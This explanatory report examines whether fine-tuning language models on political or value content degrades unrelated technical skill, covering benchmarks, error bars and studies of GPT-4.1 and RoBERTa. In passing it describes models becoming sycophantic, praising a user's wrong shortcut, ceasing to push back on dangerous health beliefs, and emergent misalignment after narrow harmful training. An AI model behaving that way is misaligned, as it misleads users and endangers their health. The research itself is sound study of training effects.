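# How fine-tuning on political or value content affects unrelated technical competence

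## What is being trained, and what counts as a loss of technical skill

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, to speak in a friendly or formal voice, or to stick to a particular position on contested subjects. Researchers do the same to study the effects. Value training is fine-tuning on political or moral content, refusals, or a persona, which is a consistent character or tone.

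Fine-tuning a model on speeches about tax policy could make it worse at writing Python, even if its developers don't intend that. A change in behaviour or skill outside the subject of the training examples is called spillover. One kind of spillover is the alignment tax, the performance a model loses on ordinary tasks because its developers trained it to be safe or to follow human preferences. Measured losses range from large to undetectable. They are easier to compare once we know what the training changes and what evidence would show a loss of skill.

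### How developers make a chat model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and, after each prediction, adjust the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions.

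Supervised fine-tuning continues training on examples of the behaviour the developers want, usually a prompt paired with a good reply. Codex was an early case with a technical aim. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took GPT models with up to 12 billion weights and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. The original GPT-3 solved none of a new set of programming problems. The fine-tuned model solved 28.8% with one attempt each, and further fine-tuning on correct standalone functions raised that to 37.7%. Value training works by the same mechanism, but usually with far less text and with political answers or polite refusals instead of code.

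Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model writes its own replies, a scorer rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Sometimes the scorer is a reward model, a second network that developers have fitted to human preferences. Sometimes it is a simple deterministic check, such as whether the final number is right or the program runs, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call a verifiable reward in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Such checks suit mathematics and code but not opinions on immigration. Developers have relied on verifiable rewards to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Wang and colleagues see no obvious structural difference between these and ordinary chat models, and developers generally make them by training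 a finished chat model further.

All training after pretraining is commonly called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvements in AI to it.

Each of these stages adjusts the same weights. A model doesn't have separate weights for arithmetic and politics, so an update that makes one answer about immigration more likely also changes weights used to add fractions. As Kaplan (2026) writes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, "a change in parameters can change behavior anywhere". LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, but these are also applied when the model adds fractions unless someone switches them off.

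This establishes only that spillover is possible. The update might be tiny, or might move the weights in directions that hardly matter for arithmetic, and we can only find out by measuring.

### Three ways to get worse at code

Suppose a model can write a function that merges overlapping hotel bookings. Its developers then give it value training, and afterwards it writes a broken version of the function for a user. At least three things could explain the failure.

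Fine-tuning may cause capability loss, meaning the model can no longer do a task even under favourable conditions. For example, a user might ask twenty times for code that checks for overlapping bookings, provide a worked example, and explain the tricky case where one booking ends on the day another begins, yet every version still fails.

A fine-tuned model may still be able to do a technical task but do it worse by default. For example, when a user suggests a shortcut that is wrong, a model that used to object may now praise the idea and implement it. If told to ignore the suggestion and check for errors, it immediately writes correct code, so its disposition has changed rather than its ability. The user still gets broken code by default, but the remedy is different from the one for lost ability because changing the instruction may be enough.

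The third possibility is a context-dependent loss. The model writes a correct booking function for a hotel, a clinic and a car-hire firm, but writes a faulty one when the prompt mentions that the bookings belong to a certain trade union. Deleting the union's name removes the fault. An ordinary benchmark would miss this loss because none of its questions mention the union.

One attempt per question cannot separate the first two cases, but repeated attempts help. Chen and colleagues popularised a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Single-attempt and many-attempt scores can move in opposite directions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues kept training a model on the same arithmetic problems. Its first guesses kept improving, but its chance of finding the answer in 100 guesses peaked within a few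 passes and then fell as the model became more confident and less varied.

A test's settings also affect whether it detects a change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then checked for self-interested or unsafe answers. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training set was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. The experiment tested values rather than skill, but a skill test run in only one configuration could miss a change in the same way.

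### The tests that recur

Most of the evidence on technical skill comes from a handful of public benchmarks, each of which yields a percentage.

GSM8K tests mathematics with grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues wrote it so that a bright middle-school pupil could solve every problem. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) describes MATH500 as a random selection of 500 competition problems from a larger collection. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a much harder school competition with 30 problems a year.

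GPQA and MMLU test knowledge and reasoning. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice science questions, on which skilled non-experts averaged 34% even with half an hour or more of web access, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Researchers often use only the hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which is broader and mostly easier, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to college mathematics.

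HumanEval, the test behind the Codex figures, has 164 hand-written Python problems, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's unit tests. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which measures instruction following with 541 prompts containing requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas.

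These tests are useful, but they leave out a lot. HumanEval, for example, doesn't measure whether code is secure. A function that unpacks uploaded archives can pass every functional test and still let a malicious archive write files wherever an attacker chooses. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six frontier coding agents 450 tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities, with specifications that never mentioned security. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best agent produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families and found that newer models write safer code than their predecessors, but that no family has eliminated the gap between working and secure code. A fine-tune could therefore leave a model's HumanEval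 score unchanged while making its code less secure.

Benchmarks also present the whole question in one message, which is not how people talk. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split test questions into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time to 15 models. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%, mostly because the models became less reliable. Their best runs were only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew a great deal. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misread what the user wants rather than losing capability. Newer work suggests that the problem persists but is not inevitable. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), models broke some previously correct behaviour in 40% to 73%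 of eight-turn coding tasks, depending on the model. But at least one model in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

### Compared with what?

Suppose a model scores 85% on GSM8K, its developers fine-tune it on partisan essays, and it then scores 81%. The political content may not have caused the drop, since any fine-tuning might have done the same. Training on a few thousand short prose answers, on any topic, could lead a model to skip the intermediate steps in math problems.

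The remedy is a control fine-tune, a second copy of the model trained in the same way on matched neutral or benign data. If the control also falls to 81%, the essays' politics did not cause the drop. A closer match between the two datasets makes the comparison more reliable. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. For twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, they trained a control on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. They kept the training settings and random seed identical, so that any difference between the two models would come from the answers.

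The study also tracked GSM8K, IFEval and a multiple-choice science test to avoid mistaking a damaged model for a malicious one. Averaged across the three tests, two of the eight models lost 6.67 and 5.85 percentage points, and the other six changed by 1.7 or less. These figures compare each model with itself before fine-tuning, not with its control, so they include any loss that the control training would also have caused.

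A fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% can be reported as a drop of 2 percentage points (pp), a 2.2% relative fall in right answers, or a 20% relative rise in wrong ones, since errors go from 10 in a hundred to 12. All three are correct, but they leave very different impressions. The drop that Laban and colleagues describe, from 90% to 65%, is 25 pp, or 28% in relative terms. Their abstract gives an average drop of 39% without stating what it is a percentage of.

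### How large a change has to be

A benchmark is a sample. The 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set stand in for all the similar problems that somebody might have written, and a different 1,319 would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. If a model gets a fraction p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score, roughly the size of a typical chance deviation, is

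$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For GSM8K at 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1319), or about 0.8 pp. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.6 pp, either way, so a change of 1 pp between two separately reported scores is well within noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 pp. At 40% accuracy, its standard error is about 9 pp and the 95% interval runs from roughly 22% to 58%.

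The same formula at 80% accuracy gives a rough guide to the rest:

| Test | Questions | Value of one question | Standard error at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 | under 0.01 pp | 0.3 pp |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 pp | 1.1 pp |
| IFEval | 541 | 0.2 pp | 1.7 pp |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 pp | 1.8 pp |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 pp | 2.8 pp |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.6 pp | 3.1 pp |
| AIME (one year) | 30 | 3.3 pp | 7.3 pp |

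Researchers can measure a change in score more precisely when both models answer the same questions, because they can see which answers changed. Suppose a model gets 1,187 GSM8K problems right before value training and 1,174 after, a fall of 1 pp. If it lost 40 problems and gained 27, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 pp, and the fall could easily be chance. If it lost 15 and gained 2, the standard error is only 0.3 pp, and the fall is probably real. Both cases produce the same overall scores, which is a good reason to publish results for each question. Even with pairing, Miller calculates that under plausible assumptions a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3 pp difference four times out of five.

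Models also vary from one run to the next, because they usually pick each token partly at random. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes those choices. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 pp and varied most on the smallest tests. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, though this cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. In a worked example from Miller with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference only from 13.2 pp to 7.5 pp.

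Training also uses random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples, and averaging over test runs doesn't remove the variation they cause. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a LoRA fine-tune run three times with only the seed changed. The three models differed from each other by more than the effect of any change of data or recipe in the study. Training is expensive, and many experiments, including that of Domingues and colleagues, train each model only once per dataset. If a single value-trained model scores 3 pp below a single control, the seed alone may explain the difference.

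The same arithmetic applies to a finding of "no change". Kaplan asks anyone who reports one to state how large a change could have gone undetected. For one fine-tune tested once on HumanEval, that is several percentage points.

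## Training GPT-4.1 on partisan economics changed its politics but not its arithmetic

*PoliTune* (2024) gave two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, a chosen ideology by changing a small subset of their weights. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) used training data that looks much more innocent. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that answers without a long chain of thought, on sets of 50 to 200 answers about subjects like tax, music and office policy. The models' politics then shifted on topics the training data didn't cover, an effect the paper calls ideological generalisation. Their scores on GSM8K, the grade-school arithmetic test, barely changed, with one large exception.

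### The training data

The main datasets share 200 technical economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base. In a single response to each question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote three answers: one from a right-leaning school of economics, one from a left-leaning school, and one in the style of a balanced textbook. On the tax base, the right-leaning answer is that taxing capital is inefficient and rates should be low. The left-leaning answer is that taxes on capital income and wealth are essential, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness and administrative cost. All three are dry academic prose because the prompt forbade mentioning political parties, politicians or culture-war topics, and moralising about fairness or freedom.

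Training GPT-4.1 on each set of answers produced three models, Econ-Right, Econ-Left and Econ-Balanced. All three share the same questions, length of training and style, so Econ-Balanced works as a control for the other two. Each set also has a version in a chatty assistant tone and another built from 62 practical business questions on topics such as portfolio allocation and pricing.

Other datasets have less to do with economics. In one pair, 100 questions about music get answers that favour either country (Music-Right) or pop, indie and hip-hop (Music-Left). In another pair, the answers come from either a snobbish classical-music lover or someone who enjoys everything. HR-DEI-Focus contains about 50 workplace questions, answered in the voice of a consultant who looks for systemic causes and focuses on the affected employee. Supplement-Promo is marketing copy whose claims all have research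 support but were selected to sell a product. Three food-safety datasets differ in how scientific their answers are.

The researchers read every answer to check that it stayed on topic. They also checked that it was factually defensible, except in one food dataset that was deliberately false. They ran a keyword filter as well, and every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation screening. Each training example was one question and one answer, with no instruction describing the slant.

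The training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, with four passes over the data, one example per update and a learning-rate multiplier of 2. It used very little text, and the HR model trained on about 28,000 tokens in total across the four passes.

### How far the politics moved

To measure a model's politics, Graham and colleagues asked it hundreds of questions and had a judge, another copy of GPT-4.1, place each answer between 0 (strongly right-leaning) and 1 (strongly left-leaning). Each model answered each question several times, and the shift on a question is the change in its average score:

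$$\text{shift} = \text{average score after fine-tuning} - \text{average score before}$$

The shift for a category, such as cultural taste, is the average shift across all its questions. A negative number is a move to the right. On criminal justice, GPT-4.1 starts at about 0.65 and Econ-Right shifts by −0.32, to about 0.33.

On topics outside economics, Econ-Right shifted by an average of −0.186 and Econ-Left by +0.168. A separate tabulation over ten ideological categories gives −0.20 and +0.20. The two business versions moved about three-quarters as far as the academic ones, and HR-DEI-Focus shifted by +0.152, about 90% of the Econ-Left figure. The result doesn't depend on AI-written data, since training on published explainers from right-leaning and left-leaning think tanks also moved the model, by −0.07 and +0.11 respectively.

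The shift extended to everyday matters such as consumer preferences (−0.18 for Econ-Right, +0.16 for Econ-Left) and food and drink (−0.11 and +0.14). Answers to nonpolitical questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, moved by 0.05 or less. Some individual answers were extreme. When asked for its view of Black people, Econ-Right attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. Econ-Left argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. Few-shot prompting with five training examples generally produced smaller shifts than fine-tuning. Mixing an equal amount of generic data into the training set weakened the effect but did not remove it.

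The training also changed how often GPT-4.1 chose between literal left and right. On questions like which way to turn at a fork, it chose right 45% of the time before training, compared with 49% for Econ-Right and 36% for Econ-Left. Econ-Right also picked starboard over port more often, but neither model changed its choices between east and west, so the paper's tentative explanation is a shallow association between words.

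A GPT-4.1 judge might share the blind spots of the models it scores. Judges from three other model families agreed closely on which topics shifted and in which direction, but less on the size of the shifts. Depending on the judge, Econ-Right's average shift ranges from −0.14 to −0.21 and Econ-Left's from +0.15 to +0.24. In a test without a judge, models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, Econ-Right 42% and Econ-Left 86%.

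The experiment was repeated with LoRA on Gemma-3 12B, a Google model with downloadable weights. The shifts were smaller but in the same directions, at −0.04 for Econ-Right and +0.09 for Econ-Left.

### Neutral data moves political scores too

An earlier experiment shows why a control is needed before crediting all of this to the political content. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) studied an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", which gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. The study trained four small open models on a neutral and a political dataset for each of four kinds of task. The neutral sets were film reviews, summaries of scientific papers, general conversations and mathematics problems. Their political counterparts were news articles labelled by leaning,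 summaries of political news, political conversations and political question-and-answer sessions.

Across two scores for each model and task, neutral data caused a statistically significant shift in 26 of 32 cases and political data in 24 of 32. In one comparison, mathematics problems moved Llama3-8B's economic score by 3.2 points, while political questions and answers moved it by only 0.4.

Kamal and colleagues' detailed results suggest that political and non-political data shift the scores about equally often. This is a narrower finding than their conclusion that the political content of the data makes no difference to the shift, because the size and direction of the shifts often differed. Film reviews moved Gemma's social score by about 0.35 points, while political news articles moved it by 2.0. General and political conversations moved Llama3's social score in opposite directions.

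The significance tests are also a problem because the study's roughly 2,700 completed questionnaires come from only 36 models, one for each combination of starting model and dataset plus the four originals. Repeating the questionnaire can't show how much a second training run would have differed. The study did train each model three times on the scientific summaries and treated the results as equivalent, but one model's score for overlap with the reference summaries ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

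Even so, a shift after political training is weak evidence that the politics caused it. Graham and colleagues trained Econ-Right and Econ-Left on the same questions with the same settings, and the two moved in opposite directions, so nothing they had in common could explain the difference. Econ-Balanced moved GPT-4.1 by −0.05, so most of Econ-Right's −0.20 on the same ten categories appears to come from its slant. HR-DEI-Focus has no right-leaning or balanced counterpart, so its shift is harder to attribute.

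Econ-Balanced sometimes moved models further right than Econ-Right did. On the Political Compass, GPT-4.1 started with an economic score of −8.4, far to the left. Econ-Right moved it to −4.0, and Econ-Balanced moved it to −3.5. Gemma shifted by −0.06 with Econ-Balanced and −0.04 with Econ-Right, although Econ-Right moved it further in the forced-choice test. The paper's proposed explanation is that balanced economics carries right-leaning implications. Another possibility is that balanced answers pull a left-leaning model towards the middle. Gemma, for example, moved right from 0.58 to 0.52, which is still slightly left of neutral.

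### Arithmetic before and after

GPT-4.1 solved 94.6% of the GSM8K problems before fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues tested 20 of their fine-tuned models, and 19 scored between 93.6% and 95.5%. These are the scores for the political datasets, with the change from the original model in percentage points:

| Training data | Right-leaning | Left-leaning | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | 94.1% (−0.5) | 94.5% (−0.1) | 94.8% (+0.2) |
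| Economics, assistant tone | 94.2% (−0.4) | 93.7% (−0.9) | 93.9% (−0.7) |
| Business and finance | 94.7% (+0.1) | 94.4% (−0.2) | 95.1% (+0.5) |
| Music, left or right | 95.5% (+0.9) | 93.6% (−1.0) | none |
| HR guidance | none | 94.9% (+0.3) | none |

The four models trained on classical or popular taste in music scored from 93.6% to 95.1%, and Supplement-Promo scored 95.5%. Across all 19 models, ten scores fell and nine rose, for an average change of −0.1 percentage points. The balanced controls are a better comparison for the six partisan economics models, which scored 0.3 percentage points lower on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

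The paper doesn't report how many problems were used. If each model took the full test of 1,319, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 pp, so a loss of one point in any single model could have gone undetected. The average is more informative, and a typical loss of more than about 1.3 pp would be hard to reconcile with it. The result is also unlikely to be due to a lucky random seed, since it comes from 19 separate training runs.

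The scores are unusually close together. By comparison, in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods meant to reduce made-up facts, two methods scored 2.3 and 5.4 percentage points below standard fine-tuning on GSM8K. The errors behind the 2.3-point gap were ordinary reasoning slips, which the study attributes to variation between training runs.

The models with the most extreme politics did not do worse at arithmetic either. Each model answered 85 provocative prompts on subjects such as race science and antisemitism, and the replies were scored from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.09. Music-Right scored 0.65, the highest of any model in the study, and also tied for the best arithmetic score.

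### The model that got worse at arithmetic

The exception was trained on false claims about food safety. The three food datasets share the same 100 questions, just as the economics datasets share their own set. Food-Scientist gives accurate answers in a scientific voice. Food-Scientish has the same accurate content in the voice of a wellness magazine. Food-Pseudo is wellness writing with false claims, such as that food with enough "vital integrity" can safely stay out at room temperature.

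The study measured two effects on the models' outlook. The first is a shift like the political one, but on a scale from rigorous (0) to credulous (1). The second is pushback, which is how firmly a model corrects users who describe dangerous beliefs, such as a plan to stop taking insulin. A pushback score of 1 is the firmest, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.74 before fine-tuning.

| Model | Claims | Voice | Shift on health questions | Pushback | GSM8K |
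|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-Scientist | accurate | scientific | −0.05 | 0.82 | 94.2% |
| Food-Scientish | accurate | wellness | +0.48 | 0.58 | 94.5% |
| Food-Pseudo | false | wellness | +0.88 | 0.10 | 78.4% |

Food-Pseudo's error rate rose 16.2 percentage points, from 5.4% to 21.6%, which is more than ten times the standard error on a full-length test. Something in the answers it was trained on must have caused the drop in performance, rather than fine-tuning itself, because the other two food models trained on the same questions with the same settings and kept their scores.

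The most obvious possible cause of lost skill is false training data. Food-Scientish became much more credulous and less willing to correct people, yet did arithmetic as well as before, so a model's outlook can change without its skill declining. Supplement-Promo's claims were slanted but true, and its arithmetic was also fine, even though its pushback fell to 0.59. If this explanation is right, a model can take on almost any ideology without losing technical skill, as long as its training data doesn't teach it to write things that are wrong.

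But Food-Pseudo differs from Food-Scientish in more than truth. It moved nearly twice as far towards credulity on health questions, and Graham and colleagues suggest that severe ideological generalisation may itself interact with a loss of capability. Music-Right counts against that explanation, since its answers to the right-wing prompts were about as extreme as Food-Pseudo's (0.65 against 0.63). It doesn't rule the explanation out, because extreme opinions are not the same as credulity and Food-Pseudo was also extreme on left-wing prompts.

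A third possibility is that the false answers taught the model to disdain careful work. One of them advises trusting the senses over thermometers and mocks scientists for fixating on specific temperatures. A model that has learned to dismiss measurement might also be careless with a word problem about the price of eggs. It would still be able to add, and a prompt telling it to calculate carefully might recover most of the missing points. The paper reports only the score, without an analysis of the wrong answers or repeated attempts, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

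Other experiments show that false training data doesn't always damage skill. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), researchers had a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each and sorted its written-out reasoning by whether the final answer was correct. They then trained some models on only the correct attempts and others on only the incorrect ones. The models trained on incorrect attempts still improved greatly at mathematics, gaining most of what the others did. The average gap between the two groups was also very small on tests of general reasoning, science and code.

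Those incorrect attempts were still attempts to solve the problem, though, so most of their steps may be sound, and a model can learn from them how to set out a calculation. Food-Pseudo's answers contain claims that GPT-4.1 would ordinarily reject, which may matter more than falsehood alone. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), whose training data includes deliberately wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, reports that training a model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned. Such training may also make a model less competent, but one food-safety model isn't enough to establish that.

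A more informative experiment would add the missing combination of false claims and a sober scientific voice, and would train several copies of each model with different seeds. If the sober falsehoods also lowered GSM8K scores, the wellness voice could not be the cause. If they didn't, the truth or falsity of the claims alone would be a poor explanation for the scores. The experiment would also include political falsehoods, because the political datasets in this study were all factually defensible and so provide little evidence about the effects of training a model on partisan lies.

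### What a grade-school test leaves open

GSM8K was the study's only test of technical skill, and it is easy for GPT-4.1, which would have missed only about 71 problems on the full test before fine-tuning. A fine-tune could make the model noticeably worse at competition mathematics without affecting its accuracy on simple word problems about shopping bills. GSM8K has also been public since 2021, so GPT-4.1 may have seen some of the problems in pretraining and could answer them partly from memory.

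GSM8K problems are also short. Suppose value training added a 0.1% chance of a mistake at every step. A five-step problem would fail about 0.5% more often, which GSM8K couldn't detect. A 200-step task, such as a long debugging session, would fail about 18% more often if the model never caught its own mistakes. Real models catch some of them, but a loss too small to detect on GSM8K could still matter a great deal for long tasks.

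The authors didn't test code at all, either for correctness or for security.

One of their checks did find a side effect outside politics. The forced-choice test presented each pair of answers in both orders, and swapping the order changed GPT-4.1's usual choice on 18% of the questions, compared with 40% for Econ-Right and 4% for Econ-Left. These were questions of opinion, so neither choice was wrong, but a model that is more easily swayed by the order of the options could also do worse on multiple-choice tests like MMLU and GPQA. A GSM8K score wouldn't show this, because GSM8K has no options to choose from.

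The result also may not carry over to reasoning models or to reinforcement learning. Graham and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on models that don't reason at length before answering, and their workshop slides list reasoning models among their next steps. A reasoning model might catch an error that value training introduced, or the training might shorten or distort its chain of thought.

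On Gemma, longer training and larger LoRA matrices both produced bigger political shifts. The GSM8K results cover only the GPT-4.1 models and a single training recipe, four passes over 200 answers. We can't tell from them whether arithmetic would start to suffer under heavier training, such as when a company trains a model on millions of tokens of value content.

Finally, arithmetic has little to do with politics. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations and found that the ideological shift weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, though it still affected a practical task involving gender bias. If distance matters in this way, word problems about eggs and bus fares are among the tasks that political fine-tuning is least likely to harm.

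## Political training and tasks whose answers touch on politics

Some tasks have a political subject but still have right and wrong answers, such as deciding whether a post is hate speech, whether a claim about crime is false, or what a table of figures shows about a gun law. Political training could cause errors more directly in these tasks than in arithmetic, because a model can answer according to its political leaning instead of the evidence. In most of the experiments below, average accuracy changed little, but a model's political leaning affected which mistakes it made.

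### Detecting hate speech and misinformation

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, on RoBERTa, a small 2019 model mainly useful for classifying text. They collected left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums, and used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text. They then continued RoBERTa's pretraining on each of the four sources separately, producing four partisan models. Finally, they fine-tuned these models and the original RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples and settings for each.

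The partisan text changed the models' politics, though usually not by much. The largest shift came from training on left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score on the Political Compass from 2.97 to −3.03. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the models to the extremes.

The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on each class, so a detector can't score well by always giving the more common answer. The two hate-speech columns show results on two versions of the same dataset.

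| Further pretraining | Hate speech, version 1 | Hate speech, version 2 | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original RoBERTa) | 88.7% | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.8% | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.8% | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| Right-leaning news | 88.5% | 89.3% | 86.5% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.3% | 89.9% | 86.0% |

Feng and colleagues describe overall performance as consistent across the models. The hate speech results fit that description, with every partisan model within 1 percentage point of the original. The misinformation results fit it less well, because the two right-leaning models lost 2.3 and 2.8 points. With 5,911 items in the misinformation test, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the choice of test items is unlikely to explain those losses.

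It's harder to say what does explain them. The researchers also collected politically centrist text, but they didn't test a detector built on it, so there is no neutral control. Further pretraining may itself have done some of the damage. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) reports that a version of RoBERTa adapted to politics did no better than the original in several cases, and sometimes did worse. But further pretraining alone can't explain why the model trained on right-leaning news scored 2.1 points below the one trained on left-leaning news. That gap must come from the slant or from something that went along with it, such as the quality of the writing.

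The results for different targets of hate speech vary more by political leaning. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Target | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

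The left-leaning models were about 1.5 points better at detecting hate speech against Black people and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning models were about 1 point better at detecting hate speech against white people. Feng and colleagues also conclude that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate speech against men, but their figures are mixed, since the right-leaning news model had the best score and the right-leaning Reddit model had the worst.

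The left-leaning models were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and missed more of it from left-leaning ones such as CNN and the *New York Times*, while the right-leaning models did the reverse. But the scores for individual outlets deserve little weight because the samples appear tiny. The left-leaning news model scored 82.35% on the *Washington Times* and 96.30% on *National Review*, which match 14 out of 17 and 26 out of 27. Its scores on the other three right-leaning outlets are also consistent with samples of fewer than 30 items. With samples that small, a single item would move a score by 3 to 7 points.

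Not all of these differences are losses of skill. Both left-leaning models failed to flag a joke accusing priests of molesting children, which the dataset labels as hate speech against Christians. Both right-leaning models flagged the joke but missed a post that complained of "race mixing with asians". The original RoBERTa flagged the post but not the joke. Accuracy on this task means agreement with the people who labelled the data, and a model whose label for a joke differs from theirs may still have interpreted it correctly. Judging whether a claim about crime rates or water bills is false depends less on opinion, so the drops in accuracy on misinformation detection are better evidence of a decline in skill.

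Feng and colleagues also combined models with different leanings into one detector. It reached 90.2% and 91.8% on the two hate-speech tests and 90.9% on misinformation, 1.4 to 2.3 points better than the best single partisan model on each. The models must therefore have made partly different mistakes. But combining models often helps even when they have the same politics, because their random errors partly cancel out. Feng and colleagues compared the combined detector only with single models, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from political variety.

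### Training on opinions and training on facts

RoBERTa was trained on political articles and forum posts, whereas chat models are usually trained on conversations. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares training on conversations with training on documents. The effect of training on liberal or conservative conversations was weaker on topics further from the training topics, but it still appeared on a gender-bias task.

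In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents that presented information about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis as fact. This changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour on practical tasks. The paper concludes that training a model to state preferences carries over into its actions more readily than presenting beliefs to it as facts does.

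If this is right, the form of the training data matters as well as its message. A developer who trains a model to argue against factory farming in conversation would risk more spillover than one who trains it on reports about conditions on farms. But the two experiments covered different subjects, which could explain part of the difference in their results. Gender bias can also change without a loss of accuracy, since a model can make the same number of errors but distribute them differently between men and women.

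### The same table about a skin cream and a gun law

A numerical problem with a political subject makes it easier to separate opinion from skill. Suppose 250 people with a rash take part in a trial of a new skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse | Share that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 150 | 50 | 150/200 = 75% |
| Did not use it | 45 | 5 | 45/50 = 90% |

People who used the cream were less likely to improve, so the trial is evidence against it. Without the last column, it is easy to reach the opposite conclusion. The cream looks effective to someone who reads only the top row, where 150 people improved and 50 got worse, or only the first column, where 150 people improved with the cream and 45 improved without it.

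The same numbers can be relabelled to make the question political. The rows become cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns become cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. Crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 90% of those without one, so the data count against the ban. A model that favours gun control might stop at "150 is more than 50", because that answer fits its position. A model that opposes gun control might not accept that answer and go on to work out the percentages. If the column headings are swapped, the correct answer is that the ban helps, and the second model is then more likely to stop too early.

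Suppose a left-leaning fine-tune reads the cream table correctly 90% of the time, whichever way the headings go. It reads the gun table correctly 95% of the time when the data show that the ban works, but only 45% when they show that it fails. Its average across the four versions is 80%. A model with damaged arithmetic might have the same average because it scores 80% on every version, so the two problems can be distinguished only by comparing scores on each version. The left-leaning model's 90% on the cream table shows that it can still do the calculation.

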